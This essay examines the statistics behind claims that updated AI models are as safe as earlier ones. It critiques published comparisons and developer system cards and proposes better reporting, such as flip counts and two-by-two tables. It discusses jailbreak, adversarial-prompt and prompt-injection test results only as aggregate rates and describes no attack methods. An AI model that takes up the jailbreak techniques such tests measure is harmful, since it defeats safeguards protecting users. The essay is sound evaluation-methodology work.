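Developers and researchers often report that a new version is safer than the old one, or about as safe. Six questions help to judge such a claim:

- Did both versions answer the same cases?
- How many answers did each version give per case?
- Did the same grader, with the same instructions, label both sets of answers?
- Did anyone run a version against itself to measure chance flips?
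- Do the results come with intervals?
- Can readers see the result for each case, or at least the number of flips in each direction?

Most published comparisons test both versions on the same cases, but few do well on the other five questions. Almost none supports a claim about a single case, though several support one about the average.

### The dispute over GPT-4

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), an early and much-discussed comparison, tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 on 100 sensitive questions. GPT-4 directly answered 21% of them in March and 5% in June, while GPT-3.5's rate rose from 2% to 8%. The evidence is strong for GPT-4's improvement (p < 0.001, one-sided Fisher's test) but borderline for GPT-3.5's regression (p ≈ 0.05).

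The dispute was about other tasks. In the first version of the paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers fell from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out that every number in the test was prime, so a model could produce that drop without losing any ability if it switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "not prime". When the researchers added composite numbers to the test, the drop between versions was smaller, from 84% to 51%. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to a programming test that failed code if the model put formatting marks around it, which the June version had started to do.

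Both objections apply to safety tests, which need harmless prompts as well as harmful ones and a grader that still scores answers correctly when their style changes.

### Two generations of four multimodal models

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports one of the largest independent comparisons. Four models that accept images as well as text each answered 726 adversarial prompts once, and their four successors later answered the same prompts once each. The prompts formed 363 pairs, with one version using an image and the other using text alone. People rated every answer from 1 (not at all harmful) to 5 (extremely harmful), producing 82,256 ratings.

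Ford and colleagues report that the attack success rate rose from 19% for GPT-4o to 27% for GPT-5, and from 9% for Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. It fell for the Pixtral and Qwen models. These rates closely match the share of ratings above 1, so an answer that a rater found "mildly harmful" counts as much as an extremely harmful one. Readers can use the published counts of ratings to try stricter definitions of a successful attack.

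| Update | Any harm | Moderate or worse | Very or extremely harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 19.2% to 26.6% | 15.2% to 12.7% | 9.4% to 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 to 4.5 | 10.7% to 19.1% | 5.7% to 8.2% | 3.2% to 4.4% |
| Pixtral 12B to Large | 62.4% to 54.9% | 53.4% to 43.4% | 37.6% to 29.2% |
| Qwen VL Plus to Omni | 38.6% to 33.9% | 30.9% to 26.9% | 20.5% to 18.2% |

GPT-5 looks worse than GPT-4o in the first column and better in the other two. Claude looks worse in all three.

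The statistical analysis gives very small p-values, but these don't establish how many of these changes exceed noise, because the analysis treats the individual rating as its unit. About 12 to 16 people rated each answer, and they all judged the same single draw from the model. If that draw happened to be unusually bad, all of their ratings went up together. The analysis accounts for differences in prompt difficulty and rater strictness, but not for random variation between answers to the same prompt.

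A more cautious check is to count each of the 363 prompt pairs once and ignore any benefit from pairing the versions. Then the rise in the first column is 2.4 standard errors for GPT and 3.2 for Claude. The fall is about 2 for Pixtral and 1.3 for Qwen, and chance could easily produce the Qwen result. In the last column, GPT's improvement is about 2 standard errors and Claude's deterioration is less than 1. The best-supported finding is that raters saw more mild harm in the newer GPT and Claude models. The data don't show convincingly that Claude's answers became more dangerous.

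A different panel rated each generation, with 17 people for the older models and 12 for the newer ones. The analysis had 29 raters in total, which implies that nobody served on both panels. General strictness in the second panel is an unlikely explanation, because it should have raised the Pixtral and Qwen ratings too. But the second panel could have been stricter about answers that don't decline outright. GPT-4o declined outright in 63% of ratings, and GPT-5 in only 0.4%. GPT-5 usually replied with something harmless instead, and deciding whether such a reply is harmless or mildly harmful takes more judgement. Raters chose the same score 79% of the time for GPT-4o and 62% of the time for GPT-5. Having the second panel rate a sample of the old answers would have shown how far the panels differed.

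The largest change by far was in GPT's attack success rate with image prompts, which rose from 9% to 27%, more than six standard errors. With text alone, the rate fell from 30% to 26%, which is within the range of chance. These figures come from the paper's results table. The main text gives much lower rates for GPT-4o (6.7% with images and 4.3% with text), but the counts of ratings agree with the table.

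Ford and colleagues could have counted flips, since every model answered the same prompts, but they report only totals for each model. Even a full list of flips would have included an unknown number caused by sampling, because each model answered each prompt only once.

### Are refusals stable within a model family?

In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) compare generations of Llama and Qwen and reach the more reassuring conclusion that refusal and compliance stay more stable within a family than between families. They tested 21 open-weight models with greedy decoding on four collections of prompts, some harmless and some harmful. Two language models from different families graded more than 7 million answers.

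The evidence that the two model families differ by more than their members do is thin. Al Hasan and Biswas used analysis of variance, which compares the differences between families with the differences inside them, and got p-values of 0.07 for needless refusals and 0.14 for harmful compliance. These values are consistent with a test on just six models, three from each family. Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that neither result is significant.

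"Stable" also covers changes users might notice. From Llama 2 7B to Llama 3.1 8B, refusals of harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups, rose from 6.6% to 8.6%. The study has more than 300,000 answers per model across its four collections, so random variation is unlikely to explain a two-point rise. Harmful compliance stayed below 0.12% throughout.

Al Hasan and Biswas did not count how many individual cases flipped between versions. They suggest that one snapshot is reasonably representative of a family, at least for the generations they tested. That may help someone choosing between Llama and Qwen, but the next Llama version would still need testing. The two graders agreed closely on needless refusals but differed substantially on harmful compliance, so the measurement that matters most for a safety regression was the less reliable one.

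### Accuracy held while refusals fell

Comparing a model with its compressed version is cleaner, because the two differ in only one respect. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks*, Twagirayezu and Mitra (2026) compressed five open-weight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on medical questions. They also gave each model 450 harmful medical requests, once each with greedy decoding, and used a keyword classifier to recognise refusals.

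The 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 7B was almost as accurate as the original. It scored 58.9% on US medical licensing questions, compared with 59.6% for the original, and both scored 61.3% on a test of detecting false statements. But the copy refused 30.7% of harmful requests, down from 37.3%, and someone checking only its accuracy would have missed that drop.

Twagirayezu and Mitra say that about one in six of the requests the original refused were complied with after compression. Their figures don't establish that. Refusals fell from 168 to 138, a net loss of 30, but the copy may also have refused some requests that the original answered. Here are three patterns that would give the same totals:

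| Refusals lost | Refusals gained | Share of old refusals lost | McNemar p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 18% | About one in a billion |
| 60 | 30 | 36% | 0.001 |
| 100 | 70 | 60% | 0.01 |

"One in six" is the lowest possible share. If this were the only comparison, the drop in the average would be significant under any of these patterns. But the study makes ten comparisons of refusals (five models at two levels of compression), so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.005, and the drop would not meet that threshold under the third pattern. Publishing the two-by-two table would have shown which pattern occurred.

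The keyword classifier used for grading is a weakness here. When compression appeared to raise Llama 3.1's refusals by 5.6%, the researchers said the classifier might have caused the apparent gain. It also measured the falls in refusals, so they deserve the same caution, although the researchers did check the classifier against a manual inspection.

Some of the most striking percentages come from few answers. Meditron, a medical model, gave 28% fewer refusals, but that was a drop from about 46 to 33. On emergency conversations, the compressed Qwen model scored 27% lower than the original (0.212, down from 0.289). There were only 19 such conversations, and the model graded its own answers. The 95% interval for the original's score ran from 0.09 to 0.49, so the researchers rightly call this result preliminary.

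Each result is a single greedy answer, so some of the lost refusals may have been near-ties between refusing and complying, where users would see little change. But near-ties should flip in both directions, so a net loss of 30 refusals suggests that they don't explain the whole loss.

### What five runs per case would add

None of these three recent studies repeated its cases, but *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) did. It tested whether models will try to persuade people of harmful things, using 600 topics, 100 in each of six categories from harmless facts to violent crime. One language model played the persuader, another played the person to persuade, and a third judged whether each message was an attempt at persuasion. The error bars come from five sampled conversations.

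With that design, an evaluator could compare two versions on a whole category, because 100 topics with five conversations each give 500 answers per version. A single topic has only five answers per version. Even the most extreme change, from no attempts in five conversations before an update to attempts in all five after it, has a p-value of 1 in 252, or 0.004. A Bonferroni correction for 600 topics requires a p-value of about 0.00008 or lower, so no topic could pass. With the Benjamini-Hochberg method, at least 48 topics would need to show that extreme change before any of them counted as significant.

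Simulated conversations also make it hard to hold a case fixed. The simulated person starts with a randomly chosen level of belief and replies to whatever the persuader writes, so two conversations on one topic soon diverge. The variation between runs comes from both the persuader model and the model simulating the person. An evaluator who wants to isolate the effect of the tested version can save the start of a conversation and have both versions write only the next message.

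### What OpenAI's system cards compare

In its card for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI compares the model mainly with GPT-5.2 Thinking. On difficult conversations based on real use, it describes the new model as generally on par with the old one, with statistically significant improvements on self-harm and non-violent crime. In tests that combine images with text, it reports small regressions on erotic content, which it says have "low statistical significance".

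Distinguishing these two kinds of result is better than treating every difference as real. OpenAI also warns that its evaluation results vary somewhat. But it does not describe the test behind the word "significant" or say whether it corrected for the number of categories. If nothing had changed in a card with 12 categories, testing each at the usual 5% level would give a 46% chance of at least one falsely significant result. A regression that is not significant may still be real.

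A nearly unchanged average can hide a change in behaviour even within one test. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations, GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, compared with 63.3% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI found that the new model asked users for much less background information. It did better when the conversation already contained enough detail and worse when something was missing, as when a user leaves out an important symptom.

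OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) mainly compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Astra performed "on par with or better than" Sol across all its evaluations of difficult harmful requests, and that a regression on hateful content in image tests was not statistically significant. For users under 18, Astra scored higher in all six categories. If neither version were better and the categories were independent, the chance of this would be 1 in 64, so the result is some evidence of a real improvement.

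However, OpenAI's choice of cases favours the new model, because it built the difficult benchmarks around conversations that its existing models did not yet handle well. Suppose two versions are each always unsafe on 50 prompts out of 1,000, with only 10 in common. Both have an unsafe rate of 5%. On a test made from the old version's 50 failures, the old version would score 0% safe and the new one 80%. The test would include none of the 40 prompts that the update broke. The effect is probably much weaker in OpenAI's benchmarks, which draw on the failures of several models, but they are still better at detecting repairs than new failures.

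OpenAI acknowledges the problem for one set of tests. Its fixed jailbreak prompts came from attacking models told to defeat earlier GPT models, so it expected those earlier models to score lower. Half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to make training data. This guards against Astra having been trained on similar attacks, but the selection effect remains because the second attacker also targeted older models. These are the tests for which the card gives 95% confidence intervals.

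Some reported gaps between versions are too large to be explained by chance. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests on its set of cyberattack jailbreaks, while Sol refuses 59%. Even if the set had only 100 prompts, that 32.5-point difference would be more than five standard errors. It is unclear how much of the gap comes from choosing prompts that had beaten older models. A fair test would also include prompts that an attacker had designed to beat Astra.

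In OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test, a model succeeds on a budget of n attempts only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all n. If the attempts are independent, a model that fails one attempt in 1,000 scores 90% on a budget of 100, and one that fails one in 100 scores 37%. Two versions that look almost identical on one attempt can therefore get very different scores over many. The test comes closer than a single-answer score to what a persistent attacker would experience, but it doesn't compare versions on fixed cases, because the attacker adapts to each version's replies.

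The older model in a comparison may also have changed since its release, because OpenAI takes its scores from the latest version. That is the right baseline for users about to be switched to the new model. But if the older model had declined since launch, its successor would be compared against lower scores, and readers would see the decline only by comparing old cards, which OpenAI advises against. Published scores can also be wrong. OpenAI corrected Astra's HealthBench scores nineteen days after publishing the model's card because it had set up the evaluation incorrectly.

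### Replaying users' conversations

For GPT-5.4, OpenAI piloted a different kind of comparison. It took recent conversations between users and GPT-5.2 Thinking, removed identifying details, deleted the last answer and had GPT-5.4 write a new one. Software labelled the new answers, and OpenAI used the labels to estimate how often the new model would break each policy in ordinary use if no other safeguards were running. For harassment, it estimated that 99.9534% of answers would be acceptable, or 466 violations per million answers.

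This method addresses the selection problem by drawing cases from what users send rather than from a list of old failures. Common requests also count for more than rare ones, so the result is closer to the expected number of unsafe answers in deployment. Both versions can receive the same conversation up to the last message, which allows a paired comparison.

It needs very large samples, though. If the old version's true rate were 466 per million, detecting a doubling with 80% probability would take about 50,000 conversations per version. OpenAI appropriately claims only that the results make "very significant increases" in bad behaviour unlikely. Smaller increases could go unnoticed, as could failures on requests that users rarely make. A request that appears in one conversation in 10 million has a 90% chance of being absent from a sample of a million.

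The old model also shaped every conversation before the final turn. If GPT-5.2 had already given half of a dangerous answer, GPT-5.4 may continue in the same way, although it might have refused at the start. A user might also have pushed harder after a different reply. OpenAI lists other difficulties, including changes over time in what users send and in its own labelling software, and recreating the original setting exactly.

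The old model's stored answer is a poor baseline because GPT-5.2 produced it in live use, possibly with tools or settings that the replay lacks. It would be better to have both models regenerate the last message through the same software, at least twice each. This would measure how much each version's answers vary between runs, as well as how much the two versions differ. Conversations where the versions differed could then go to the second stage of a screening test. OpenAI could publish the number of flips while keeping the conversations private.

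### Google and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), a model card from August, compares the model with Gemini 3.6 Flash. The card is an example of a developer reporting a measured decline and still concluding that little has changed. According to Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page, cards for two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon, followed in September and October.

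| Automated test | Change from Gemini 3.6 Flash (points) | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe text answers | +1.17 | Worse |
| Unsafe answers in several languages | −0.48 | Better |
| Unsafe answers about images | None | Same |
| Tone of refusals | −0.47 | Worse |
| Unjustified refusals | +0.84 | Worse |

Google DeepMind concludes that the new model "performs similarly" on safety and tone. The model card gives neither the starting rates nor the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether that is true. If 1% of the old version's text answers were unsafe, a rise of 1.17 points would more than double the rate and would be statistically significant with about 900 prompts. If the old rate was 20%, the same rise would be a relative increase of only 6% and would need about 9,000 prompts to be significant.

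Because the company expects its automated scores to vary, it has people check the content that the system flags, a useful step that many others don't report. These reviewers found that the losses were "overwhelmingly" either false alarms or not egregious. A violation that isn't egregious is still a violation, so giving the two counts separately would show how much of the 1.17 points was real. To correct the difference fairly, the reviewers would also have to check the old version's flagged answers and a sample of the answers that passed.

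The wording of these conclusions doesn't seem to follow a fixed rule. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, says that the model "outperforms" Gemini 3.0 Pro across safety and tone. It lists a change of +0.10% for text safety, with the note "non-egregious". If the plus sign means the same as in the August card, that is a slight deterioration. A change this small is probably unimportant, but it can't support a claim of better performance on that test. Stating a margin in advance would make "similar" mean the same thing in every card.

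In its summary for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic also says that the model performs much like earlier ones on prompts about the company's usage policy and users' wellbeing, and that its overall performance is comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic adds that Sonnet 5 tends to raise concerns about a request's purpose earlier in a conversation, a change in handling that a safe/unsafe score could miss entirely. Anthropic also updated its multi-turn tests to keep up with new forms of attack, which makes them more relevant but makes the results harder to compare with those in older cards.

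Here is how the recent comparisons answer the questions about repetition, grading and uncertainty:

| Comparison | Answers per case | Grader | Same-version baseline | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ford and colleagues | 1 | Different panels of people | No | Yes, but too narrow |
| Al Hasan and Biswas | 1, greedy | Same two models | No | Significance test between families |
| Twagirayezu and Mitra | 1, greedy | Same keyword classifier | No | For accuracy, not refusals |
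| GPT-6 Astra, difficult requests | Not stated | Automated | Not reported | For fixed jailbreak tests only |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Not stated | Automated, with human checks | Not reported | No |

Xu and Wu compared three GPT versions using 50 answers per question, which shows that researchers outside the developers can produce much better-supported comparisons of current commercial models. Their questions tested accuracy, so an equivalent study of harmful requests would fill a gap.

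### The case for publishing only averages

Developers have good reasons not to publish every test case. A list of prompts that reliably draw dangerous answers would help attackers, particularly if it showed which ones started working after the latest update. Prompts taken from real conversations may also reveal something about the people who wrote them, even with their names removed.

Publishing a test's prompts can also make its later results misleading. The prompts can end up in training data, and a model may then handle them well without having become safer in general. Tests can overlap with training data even without publication. OpenAI says that the prompt-injection tests in its GPT-5.4 card (which hide instructions in material the model reads) came from the same data it used for training, so they don't measure how the model handles new attacks. Private prompts that the developer keeps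 out of training avoid both problems.

Testing each prompt many times also takes much more work. A company with 5,000 prompts needs 10,000 answers to compare two versions once, and a million to compare them with 100 answers per prompt from each version. People may have to read many of those answers. Publishing flips from single answers would take less work, but it would present many chance flips as regressions. Readers who don't know how often results flip between runs of the same version might be better informed by a sound average than by a long list of false alarms.

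These are strong arguments for keeping prompts secret but weaker ones for withholding counts. A developer could publish a two-by-two table for each harm category without revealing any prompts or running more tests. Running each version twice would provide the baseline, and would take 20,000 answers instead of 10,000 in the example. Developers could also give each private prompt a permanent code number, so that readers could see, for example, that case 4,127 had failed, passed and failed again over three releases without seeing the prompt itself.

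The most sensitive cases could go to an outside evaluator who is allowed to see the prompts and publish the verdicts. OpenAI already retests Astra on jailbreaks found in earlier rounds of testing, and a single reversal on such a list matters. OpenAI could make these retests much more informative, without describing any of the attacks, by reporting how many old jailbreaks it retested, how many times it tried each one and how many worked again.

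The drawback of keeping the same private cases for several years is that models eventually pass nearly all of them. OpenAI replaced its earlier jailbreak benchmark with a harder one before releasing GPT-5.4. New tests are necessary, but a test that every model passes can still detect an old fault if it returns. A developer can run the retired set less often and publish only the failures.

### What official guidance asks for

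NIST's voluntary guidance covers statistical practice and does not assess particular safety claims. Its January 2026 draft, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*, recommends that evaluators report statistical uncertainty and describe how they ran the test. Its February 2026 report on statistical models distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. A developer who applied that distinction to a system card would have to say whether "no less safe" refers to its own list of prompts or to similar requests in general.

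The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can choose to sign, comes closer to addressing updates. Its safety and security chapter covers the most advanced models. It lets a signatory treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model that has already been fully assessed, and then skip some of the work, including evaluation by independent evaluators. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Another is that the company knows of no difference between the models that could reasonably be expected to increase the risk.

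Requiring this on every relevant benchmark is stricter than comparing one overall average, as is the rule that every slice must pass. But the code doesn't put a number on "negligible". If a company took it to mean within the benchmark's sampling error, a smaller test would have a wider margin and be easier to pass. A non-inferiority test with a fixed margin would remove the incentive to use small tests.

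The rule also focuses on large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or major cyberattacks, rather than everyday safety regressions. For those risks, a low benchmark score often means that a model lacks a dangerous ability. But a new version could be no more capable than the old one and still give an unsafe answer to a question about suicide that the old one handled safely. Neither NIST nor the code requires developers to count such reversals.
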